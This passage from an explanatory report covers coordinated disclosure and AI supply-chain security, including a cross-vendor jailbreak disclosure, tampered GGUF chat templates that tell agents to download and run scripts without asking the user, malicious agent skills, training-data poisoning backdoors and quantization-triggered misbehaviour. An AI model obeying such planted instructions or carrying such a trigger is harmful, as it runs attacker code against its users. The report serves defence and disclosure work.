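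The company sent its report to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. Three days later, CERT/CC started contacting chip makers and assigning a CVE identifier, and set 11 December as a provisional publication date. The report also went to the Khronos Group, an industry body that maintains standards for programming these chips, and Khronos put the researchers in touch with people at the affected makers. Google, Microsoft and other software companies joined the effort later.

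The full list of affected companies was not known until the last week before publication. Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and saw the leak on chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. The Imagination chips it tested seemed safe, but two days before publication Google reported that some other Imagination chips were affected. Imagination was already part of the case and had released a fix in December. This is a good reason for a coordinator to include companies whose products resemble the faulty ones, even if no fault has been found in them.

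Some makers asked for more time, so on 22 November Trail of Bits moved publication to 16 January 2024. They had 125 days in all, and this is how far they had got by then:

| Maker | Position at publication |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Arm | Both had confirmed that their chips were not affected |
| Intel | No reply, but the one or more chips tested showed no leak |
| Imagination | Fix available since December |
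| Qualcomm | Patch for some devices |
| Apple | First reply three days earlier; newest chips fixed, but a MacBook Air still leaked in a test on 10 January |
| AMD | Still affected, and still looking for a remedy |

The coordinator could not have set a publication date if it had waited for every repair. Through publication, programmers at least learned that they could protect their users by erasing the memory before each program finished. Trail of Bits warned that many would find this difficult because the relevant code is often deep inside other people's libraries. CERT/CC also expected that a full solution would need chip makers, library providers, system integrators and standards bodies.

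### A jailbreak that worked on eight services

Chip makers could test whether memory leaked. A 2025 case was harder to settle because the parties disagreed about whether anything was broken. Two people had each reported a jailbreak that worked on many services with almost the same wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services for the first jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and seven for the second.

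CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first five had 50 days to respond, Meta had 38 and X had 17. CERT/CC gives no reason for the difference.

DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. The table of vendors' responses lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first method, although the same document says the method works on DeepSeek. The table has no statement from the other six developers and no entry for Microsoft, even though Copilot is on the affected list. Yet according to the summary, various vendors had made statements and changed their services. Readers cannot tell which services are now safer. CERT/CC could set a date and publish, but it had no power to make developers answer and no agreed test of whether a chatbot was fixed.

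A coordinator may not find anyone to contact. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no disclosure channel. In a separate grouping, it classed 44% of vendors as "silent" because their policies omit AI. The silent vendors were often firms that build applications on generative AI, like the vendor of the hiring assistant.

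Contracts can also keep a report from reaching other developers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that require a non-disclosure agreement. These agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic has since opened a programme without such an agreement for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with hacking. This programme explicitly lets researchers tell other affected developers, which shows that the restriction isn't necessary for every kind of dangerous finding.

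### Deciding whether a report is valid

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a procedure that could have helped with DeepSeek's objection. It compares a model's behaviour with its model card, a document that describes the model and its intended uses, rather than relying on a general definition of a vulnerability as software disclosure does.

Under "intent", the card would have to explain what the system is for and make measurable promises, such as a maximum error rate. Under "scope", it would have to list problems the vendor cannot or will not resolve in the next year. A flaw is unexpected behaviour that falls outside both.

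A reporter submits sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that those outputs violate the model card. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card. If the vendor rejects the report for any reason, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. CVE and the bounty companies already have appeals processes, but this panel would also judge statistical evidence and could examine the vendor's confidential data.

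Suppose the hiring assistant's card promised that no more than 1% of unqualified applicants would reach a shortlist. The analyst's 12 successes in 200 trials would be strong evidence of a violation. The vendor might object that the analyst had picked unusual CVs. The panel could then ask for the vendor's own test results and settle the matter without either side publishing applicants' data.

The vendor writes the card, which is an obvious weakness because a vague card commits the vendor to little. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the card for one Mistral model was too sparse for their process. Their remedy is a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose within scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never planned for it. They don't specify how many people is enough, and a developer would have an incentive to argue for a high threshold. The DEF CON event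 described earlier was a planned trial of the procedure, but working with volunteers at a hacker convention is a much easier test than dealing with a company that has a product to defend.

### A central body for AI flaws

Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed an AI Disclosure Coordination Center in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's summary, it would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including data providers, model developers, hosting sites, application makers and government agencies. The public would hear about it after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of that delay and handle requests to extend it.

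CERT/CC already does much of this for software. The AI proposal adds the assumption that a flaw in one general-purpose model is often present in others, so a report should go to several developers even if the finder tested only one. It also extends the list of recipients to companies along the supply chain. This is the hardest part, because companies often build models into products without telling the public. The centre could warn the hiring assistant's vendor only if it knew which model the vendor used, so a register of firms willing to receive warnings would be a useful start.

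The two proposals complement each other, since Cattell and colleagues deal mainly with whether a report is valid and Longpre's group with who should receive it. *Position* (2024) similarly calls for an independent third party to monitor AI security incidents and advise those affected, but lists unsolved problems such as protecting intellectual property and getting the right company to accept responsibility. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want a clearinghouse, which would grade jailbreaks on one scale and notify every affected developer at once, removing delays like the 33 days between the first and last notifications in the 2025 case. It would pay finders from a fund that developers contribute to and publish how long each model took to fix.

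Parts of this now exist. FLARE-AI's reports go to CERT/CC's Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), and a separate AI response team at the same institute helps to review them, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also worked on a common severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that developers still generally graded reports themselves and decided alone how quickly to respond. A central place to send reports is of limited use until developers commit to responding to the ones it forwards.

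### What "fixed" can mean for a model

Each of the usual fixes for a flawed model may leave part of the problem unsolved. The table applies them to the sentence that makes the hiring assistant rank weak CVs higher.

| Remedy | What the vendor does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains the model on examples in which the sentence makes no difference | Other wordings may work, and other applicants' scores may change |
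| Filter | Screens CVs for the sentence and close variants before scoring | Some variants get through, and some honest CVs do not |
| Changed permission | Stops the assistant from rejecting people or booking interviews by itself | The score is still wrong, and a busy recruiter may trust it |
| Withdrawal | Switches off scoring | Employers lose the service, and other products built on the same model keep running |

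Filters are often the quickest fix. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, because a filter can stop an attack quickly without changing how the underlying model would respond to it.

A filter also makes mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 CVs contain some version of the trick, and that the filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will catch 95 and miss 5, but it will also flag 99 applicants who did nothing wrong, which is more than half of everyone it flags. If the vendor rejects flagged CVs automatically, the fix will unfairly exclude those 99 applicants. Sending flagged CVs to a recruiter would be safer.

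Restricting a model's permissions or withdrawing it limits the damage without repairing the model, which is useful when nobody knows the cause yet. Withdrawal can be fast if the developer runs the model on its own servers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that the US government reportedly had Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its launch, after an alleged jailbreak related to hacking. Cattell and colleagues add the option of redefining the model's purpose. This can be honest if the developer warns users not to rely on the model for something it does badly, but it can also let the developer close a report by changing the documentation instead of the model.

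Any of these changes needs a new test. If the vendor tests only the reported sentence, a filter that blocks that exact wording will pass. The test should also include wordings that the engineers did not use while building the fix, and ordinary CVs to check whether their scores have changed. Cattell and colleagues also want vendors to keep the original samples and rerun them periodically, since a flaw that disappears from one version can return in a later one. Outsiders can't easily repeat these tests on a model hosted on the developer's servers, because they may not know which version they are using and can't reproduce the original flaw once the developer has changed the model.

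Anyone can download an open-weight model, so outsiders can test an old version for as long as they like, but the developer can't withdraw it. Deleting the file from a website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone running a copy can leave out any filter the developer recommends.

Adopting the corrected version may also take firms a lot of work. The hiring assistant's vendor would have to repeat its further training on the new model, test the results and move 200 employers to the new release. Until then, the vendor would need its own filter. When the developer of an open-weight model releases a fix, everybody downstream still has to repair their own systems, so a coordinator should allow time for that.

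### Five developers and one publication date

Suppose a flaw affects models from five developers, who need 10, 20, 30, 45 and 120 days to fix it. The coordinator has scheduled publication of the flaw for day 90, and the slowest developer asks for a delay.

| Developer | Repair ready | If publication is on day 90 | If publication is on day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 10 | Ready 80 days before | Ready 110 days before |
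| B | Day 20 | Ready 70 days before | Ready 100 days before |
| C | Day 30 | Ready 60 days before | Ready 90 days before |
| D | Day 45 | Ready 45 days before | Ready 75 days before |
| E | Day 120 | Flaw public for 30 days with no repair | Ready on the day |

Publishing on day 90 puts E's users at greater risk for 30 days, because attackers can read about a flaw that E hasn't fixed. Waiting until day 120 avoids this, but anyone who has already found the flaw can use it against those users for all 120 days. From day 10 onwards, an attacker might also work out the flaw by comparing A's old and new models. While the flaw stays unpublished, E's customers don't know to switch the product off or add a filter.

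Delay can also harm the other developers' users. If A's model is open-weight, the firms that downloaded it are protected only once they install the new version, and without a public warning, many will see no reason to install it quickly. If the hiring assistant runs on A's model, waiting for E could leave the 200 employers that use it exposed for another month, even though A finished its fix on day 10.

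Schneier's idea of adding up danger over time helps to compare the two dates for E's users. Let the danger be 1 unit a day while the flaw is secret and *k* units a day once it is public:

waiting = 120 × 1 = 120

publishing on day 90 = 90 × 1 + 30 × *k*

If publication makes attacks more likely, *k* is above 1 and waiting is better for them. But publication may also make E work faster. If E's last 30 days of work shrank to 12, in line with the factor of two and a half that Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated for software vendors, the total with publication would be 90 + 12*k*, which is less than 120 as long as *k* is below 2.5. *k* would probably be higher than that for a jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste, but it might be lower for an attack that needs rare equipment or access to the developer's network.

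This calculation counts only E's users, and it ignores that a firm deadline can make E assign more engineers in the first week. If the coordinator always waits for the slowest developer, that company decides how long everyone else stays uninformed. The coordinator's best course is therefore to keep day 90 for a public warning, press E to have a filter or a restriction in place by then, and hold back the working details until day 120. It should agree to a short, fixed extension only if E can show what the extra time will achieve. The chip case went roughly this way, with one 36-day extension and then publication, although AMD had no fix.

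### More reports than people can handle

Coordinating a fix depends on somebody having time to read the report. In 2026, AI tools made it so easy to find bugs in ordinary software that some projects could barely keep up with the reports. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program included in many products, stopped paying bounties for bug reports in January. Security reports to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about 9 a month to 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the security mailing list for its kernel, the core of the system, almost unmanageable.

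Many people now use similar models to search the same popular code, so they find the same vulnerabilities. A library can receive one vulnerability "described five different ways from five reporters in one week" (quoted in Openwall, 2026). Even if all five reports are correct, a volunteer has to read each one to discover that they match.

Repairs are falling behind too. An undated count from a bug-finding programme at Trail of Bits covers 2,036 reports on 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them (23%), and another 213 (10%) had a proposed fix waiting. The remaining 1,357 had neither, though some may have been false alarms, since the total includes reports closed in triage. Varun Badhwar, who heads the security company Endor Labs, said that fewer than 5% of the thousands of vulnerabilities recently found and validated in open-source software had been patched. His company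 sells help with this problem and he gave no details of the sample, so the Trail of Bits figures are the better guide, at least for projects that get help with patches.

In March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others responded by giving $12.5 million for open-source security. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the funding and described an unprecedented influx of reports. Two larger efforts that summer aimed to sort those reports before they reach maintainers.

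### Akrites and Gold Eagle

Akrites is an industry project that the Linux Foundation announced on 25 June 2026. Its founding members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Members share one response team and one disclosure procedure for critical open-source software. The team is meant to work out which reports describe the same bug and coordinate a repair in confidence, instead of each company writing to the maintainers separately. Pat Opet, the security chief of JPMorganChase, another founding member, said maintainers should receive confirmed vulnerabilities with well-tested proposed fixes. The fix then goes into the original project on the maintainers' terms, so that all users can get the same version.

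If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will repair it. Openwall stresses that this applies only to abandoned packages. An overworked volunteer who still answers e-mail remains responsible for repairs, and benefits only if Akrites actually reduces the number of messages they receive or supplies usable patches.

Gold Eagle is the US government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June, and it launched on 14 July. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order makes it responsible for coordinating who scans which software, validating the vulnerabilities found, setting priorities for repair and distributing patches. Cybersecurity Dive reports that its core is VINCE. Akrites mostly deals with duplicates after several people have found the same bug, while Gold Eagle also tries to prevent them by steering bug hunters towards software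 that nobody else is examining.

There is little published evidence of results. The White House (2026) said at launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. The Akrites announcement contains only plans. Neither statement includes a count of duplicates removed, reports confirmed or patches installed, so neither can show that maintainers' workload has fallen. Opet wants Akrites to measure success by whether patches reach real systems, which would be a much better test than the number of reports it handles.

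Gold Eagle also depends on companies trusting it with the vulnerabilities they find, as GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* points out. The officials in charge include the director of the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones, so a company outside the United States might hesitate to send Gold Eagle a vulnerability that hasn't been fixed. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes a growing number of alternatives, including new federal, state and private schemes. Unless these schemes compare their cases, each could send maintainers its own version of the same report.

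### Recognising duplicate reports about AI

Akrites and Gold Eagle handle software bugs that people find with AI, rather than flaws in AI systems. A fault in the hiring assistant's CV-reading library could qualify for either scheme, but a model that scores older applicants lower would not. Like these schemes, an AI incident forum can check and combine reports before passing them on, but duplicates will be harder to recognise.

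Two software reports are duplicates if they lead to the same faulty code, but a model's faults can't be traced to a line of code in this way. If five analysts find five different sentences that raise the score a model gives a CV, they may have found one fault or five. The forum could store the samples from each report, ask the vendor for a trial repair and rerun all the samples on the repaired model. Sentences that stop working after the repair probably belong in one case, and any that still work need further investigation. This takes more effort than comparing code, so the forum needs staff and computing power for testing as well as people to read the forms.

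The forum should also keep a record of duplicate reports. Five independent discoveries in a week suggest that an attacker could find the flaw just as easily, which is a reason to publish sooner. If the forum deleted four of the reports as clutter, the coordinator would lose that information.

A forum could reduce its workload by refusing any report without a failure rate from at least 200 trials. The analyst in the earlier example could meet that rule, but a rejected applicant with only one CV and one unexplained score could not. It would be better to accept short reports from the public, group those that name the same product, and have staff run the trials when several reports suggest the same problem. Staff will need time set aside for this work because FLARE-AI and Gold Eagle both use VINCE, and a complaint about a hiring model could otherwise wait behind thousands of software bugs.

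## How AI supply chains are compromised

A weakness in a downloaded component can be accidental, as with Log4j, or deliberate. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something that other people will install, so a single intrusion can reach many organisations. Attackers have more places to do this in AI products, which depend on models, datasets and written instructions from strangers as well as ordinary code.

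### From training data to finished product

A model developer collects text, much of it from the public web, trains a model on it, and uploads the model to a hub such as Hugging Face. The vendor of the hiring assistant downloads the model from the hub, or picks it from a cloud provider's catalogue and runs it on the provider's computers, and builds its product on it.

| Link | Who controls it | What a firm further along can inspect |
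|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who can edit a web page that the developer collects, then the developer | Its own data; usually not the developer's |
| Trained model | The developer | The file's numbers, but not everything they will make the model do |
| Model hub | The uploader controls the files, the hub controls account names and removals | The uploader's name, the files and their history |
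| Cloud catalogue | The cloud provider, which may fetch the model from a hub | The model's name and description |
| Libraries | The maintainers, and anyone who steals their publishing keys | Every line of open-source code, if it has the time |
| Agent tools and extensions | Their authors | Instructions and scripts that it installs; not the code of a remote service |
| Finished product | The vendor | Employers see the screens and the scores |

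People may not inspect a component even when they can. Libraries depend on other libraries, so the hiring assistant may contain packages that nobody at the vendor chose or has heard of.

### Model files that run code

A model file needs to hold little more than numbers, but many developers save models with Pickle, a Python format that can also contain program instructions. The computer runs those instructions while it loads the file, so a malicious file can give an attacker control of the machine before the user has even used the model. Hugging Face warns users about this and scans uploaded files, but it has not banned the format, which remains very popular.

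In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced finding two models on Hugging Face with code that gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either, because the files were damaged partway through and the scanner checked whether a file was valid before looking for dangerous instructions. The program that loads a model works through the file in order, so it ran the harmful code at the beginning before it reached the damage. ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January, 17 days before the public learned of the case. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed the scanner to handle damaged files.

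ReversingLabs thought the two models looked like tests of a new method and identified no victims. The security company Rapid7 has also found Pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that install remote-control programs. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after open-source projects, lists the two models ReversingLabs reported as *nullifAI* in an open catalogue of supply-chain compromises.

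Attackers have also exploited files that don't run code on loading. In November 2026, a scan of 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories found five malicious ones that used GGUF, a common format for running language models on a personal computer. The Russian-language article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that the attackers hid a Windows program at the end of some model files, in a part that the software running the model doesn't read. They also changed the chat template, the text pattern that wraps each message before the model receives it, so that the model began every answer with a command for the user to run. Chatting with the model was harmless by itself, but running the command started the hidden program, which could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

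Two of the five repositories worked this way. The other three targeted AI agents that can run commands on a computer, and their templates contained instructions for the agent to download and run a script without asking the user. The Hong Kong reporter 黃 writes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the attackers first published clean models to attract downloads and changed the templates on 26 November. Hugging Face had removed all five repositories by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads. That figure includes people who downloaded a clean version or never ran the command, so the number of victims is probably much lower.

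Pillar Security (2025) had publicly warned 16 months earlier that attackers could hide instructions in GGUF chat templates, and that a repository's web page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained another. It reported this in June 2025 to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models. Their replies indicated that they didn't consider it a vulnerability in their platforms and that users were responsible for vetting models. As in the ShadowRay case, this left users to find the problem themselves, and few could have done so if the page they checked showed a clean template.

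### Poisoned data and altered weights

An attacker can also change what a model learns by planting harmful examples in its training data, which is called data poisoning. This can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally otherwise, so standard tests are likely to miss the backdoor.

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 260 billion tokens of training text (words or parts of words), 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On that assumption, larger models would take more documents to poison because they train on more text.

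Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish. A model that learned the backdoor would produce nonsense after the trigger and write normally without it.

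The researchers measured nonsense by its perplexity, which shows how hard a text is to predict. If *pᵢ* is the predicted probability of the *i*-th token and *N* is the number of tokens, then:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*]

A perplexity of 50 means each token is about as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely options. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

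With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked on every size of model, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those documents made up a tiny part of the largest model's training data:

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. As developers collect more of the web, an attacker has more places to plant documents but needs to plant roughly the same number.

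Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned the further training of two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that they would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. This experiment is the closest to the case of the hiring assistant. Someone who added a modest number of false records to the vendor's hiring data might teach the assistant to favour CVs containing a certain phrase, although the researchers did not test that behaviour.

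These experiments don't demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial assistant. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and a subtler behaviour might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how much it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The 13-billion-parameter limit matters less, because the number of documents needed did not grow across a roughly twentyfold range of model sizes.

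Besides poisoning, an attacker can plant hidden behaviour by altering a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates this with quantization, which rounds the weights so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The researchers trained models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once rounded. In tests on three language models, the gap in behaviour between the full-precision and rounded versions was 88.7% for writing insecure code and 85.0% for inserting content of the attacker's choice. If the vendor tested the original model and then installed a rounded copy, its tests would have missed the problem. It should test the exact file it plans to use.

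### Hijacked packages and borrowed names

The best-documented attack on an AI library was against LiteLLM, on 24 March 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program switch between models from different companies, and programmers install it 15 to 20 million times a week. Products that use it often hold access keys to several AI services, which makes the package attractive to thieves.

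The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. They belonged to a group called TeamPCP, which had already compromised several other developer tools, including Trivy, according to Datadog Security Labs. LiteLLM's release system ran Trivy, and the compromised scanner exposed the key for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. The attackers used the key to upload two versions to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which programmers install Python libraries. Both versions collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. The second version ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM (Corgea, 2026).

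The attack was discovered because the attackers made a mistake. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) describes how the malware kept starting new copies of itself until it crashed a computer at the company, which sells AI research agents. A code editor plugin that depended on LiteLLM had automatically downloaded the compromised version. An engineer traced the crash with the help of Anthropic's coding agent, and FutureSearch alerted PyPI, e-mailed LiteLLM's maintainers and published a warning.

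The project's own discussion page was little help in raising the alarm. Someone with the owner's account closed the public thread about the attack as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the maintainer's accounts. Thirteen people reported the malware using a button on PyPI, which didn't depend on the project.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later, for a total exposure of about two and a half hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives only about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the registry and is better placed to know. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times during the two and a half hours. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations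 a minute, there would normally have been about 258,000 downloads in those 152 minutes, so nearly half of all installations took the newest version without checking. Users of LiteLLM's official ready-made package were not affected because it specified exact versions of its components. PyPI now advises developers to wait a few days before installing new releases, except for security fixes.

The attackers could keep using the stolen keys after the package was removed. Mercor, a recruiting start-up that uses AI, was one firm that reported a breach, according to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*. A criminal group called Lapsus$ then offered for sale what it said were 4 terabytes of Mercor's data.

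In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack might have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines, the automated systems that build and test software. Corgea notes that these estimates reconstruct who was exposed in the wider campaign, and that many of the organisations may have lost their keys through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that another firm, Hudson Rock, examined an archive of the stolen material and counted 433,909 files, of which 118,829 came from build machines. That total nearly matches CloudSEK's 434,000, which suggests that CloudSEK's figure counts files rather than pipelines. Yet the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, presents both of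 CloudSEK's estimates as the attack's impact. The entry is dated 11 August, 140 days after the attack.

An attacker may be able to take over a trusted model name without stealing a key. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's account and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an author deleted an account, anyone could register it again and upload a different model under the old name. Software that fetched the model by name would then receive the replacement. The danger was harder to spot if the author had first transferred the model to a new owner, because Hugging Face redirected requests from the old name to the new one. Software using the old name kept working until somebody registered the old account and broke the redirection.

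The two researchers, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google and Microsoft. They registered one from each and uploaded models that gave them access to the machines running those models. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. The attack was a demonstration and had no victims. They told Google in February 2025 and published in September. Google now checks every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment.

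Attackers can also imitate a trusted name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI privacy tool posted under the account name "Open-OSS". Its page had instructions to run a script, which installed a password stealer on Windows computers. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers that number almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. A firm that chose its models by popularity would have been an easy target. HiddenLayer found the malware on 7 May and published its warning for people who had downloaded the tool before Hugging Face took it down.

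### Malicious skills for agents

Many agents can install skills, which are small packages of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that teach them a task such as summarising videos. *MalSkillBench* (2026) distinguishes three places where an attacker can put harmful content: the description that helps an agent decide when to use the skill, the instructions it then follows, and the scripts it runs. The attacker doesn't need a software vulnerability. As Unit 42 explains, an installed skill can act with all the agent's access, including files and accounts the user is logged in to.

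OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. In early 2026, the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (The Hacker News, 2026). Of these, 335 asked users to install an additional program that was actually a password stealer for Apple computers.

*Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) dates the discoveries to between 27 January and 1 February. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, published the notice on 4 February, only three days after the last discovery. The warning did not stop similar attacks. In June, the EU institutions' emergency team described a fake skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked both developers and agents into running harmful installation steps, according to *SKILLLITE*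 (2026).

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary enormously:

| Who counted | What they examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 (12%) |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the platform's first weeks | About 17% |
| Cisco, cited by *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub | More than 800 (roughly 20%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills from public registries | 157 (0.16%) |

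The last figure comes from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), which covered far more skills and counted one as malicious only after confirming its harmful behaviour. The others describe a single young marketplace during an attack. One attacker can also distort the totals, as in the larger study, where a single attacker was behind 54.1% of the malicious activity. A user choosing a skill today can't infer its risk from any of these percentages. The study's results on reporting are somewhat encouraging, because the platforms removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers notified them.

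### Ordinary malware and learned behaviour

Most of these attacks delivered ordinary malware. The LiteLLM versions stole keys, nearly all the malicious skills that Koi found installed a known password stealer, and the fake OpenAI tool did much the same. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that in late November 2026, attackers created 3,501 Hugging Face pages that advertised video game cheats and led to another password stealer. Attackers used AI tools as bait or AI platforms to post it, but security teams already knew this kind of malware. Older software security methods therefore still apply to most AI supply-chain incidents.

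Attacks on chat templates and skills partly resemble ordinary malware, but the harmful part may be a sentence addressed to a model. Backdoors in a model's weights differ most from ordinary malware.

| Where the harm lies | Can a defender find it by reading the file? | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Program code, as in LiteLLM | Yes, although it may be well hidden | Delete the package and anything it installed, and replace the stolen keys |
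| Written instructions, as in a chat template or skill | Often, but harmless-looking words may have harmful effects on some models | Delete the text and undo whatever the agent did |
| Learned behaviour, as in a poisoned model | No; the defender sees only numbers and has to provoke the behaviour | Replace or retrain the model, then test it again |

Attackers have little reason to poison a model's learned behaviour when they can steal passwords and cryptocurrency with a fake installer. Recorded incidents may also understate how often models are poisoned, because poisoning is much harder to notice. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware when a computer crashed, but a poisoned model can work normally for everyone who doesn't use the trigger.

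Suppose somebody had planted a backdoor in the hiring assistant that put any CV with a secret phrase on the shortlist. If the vendor tested 10,000 unsuitable CVs without the phrase and none got through, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate would extend to only 0.04%. That would be reassuring about ordinary CVs, but the failure rate for CVs with the phrase could still be close to 100%. Even if an analyst found the phrase and reported it, the vendor could not tell from the model file whether an attacker had planted the behaviour or the model had accidentally learned it from old hiring records. To find out, the vendor would have to search the training data and ask the model developer to do the same.

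## How a community traces and contains a compromised component

Suppose the developer of the hiring assistant's underlying model discovers that somebody planted a backdoor in version 2, and publishes a warning. The assistant's vendor has to find out whether it uses version 2, check where its copy came from, take the model out of service and tell the 200 employers. Open-source communities have built tools for each of these steps, but many public models lack the records the tools need.

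### Looking up the component

The vendor would first search its AI bill of materials, the machine-readable list of what its product contains. Two formats are in wide use: CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began with ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. Part of the vendor's list might look like this:

| Entry | Hiring assistant, release 4.2 | Use after the warning |
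|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor's own adapted version | Identifies what the vendor must replace |
| Derived from | The developer's model, version 2 | Shows that the warning may apply |
| Hash of the original | A short code calculated from the downloaded file | Distinguishes this file from any other |
| Supplier | The hub account that published the file | Shows where the copy came from |
| Datasets | The vendor's hiring records; the developer's text is unknown | Shows what the vendor can and can't search |

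The list proves only that its author recorded these components. The vendor may have forgotten one, or replaced the model without updating the entry.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on what a bill of materials for AI should contain. The guidance lists 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the bill itself, the system, its models, datasets and infrastructure, and its security and performance. The most useful elements for tracing are the model's identifier and hash, and a dependency element, which records when one component includes another or largely derives from it. The guidance also suggests naming the base model in a general description, where software would have more trouble finding it.

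CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with 17 partner organisations and published in July 2026, covers all software. It adds no fields for AI and allows a list to leave out files that aren't code, so a vendor could follow it and still omit a model's weights. Under the guidance, a list's author should state whether missing information is unknown to them or being withheld, a rule that AI lists badly need. The guidance also aims for lists complete enough that a user can rule out a problem when the faulty component isn't listed.

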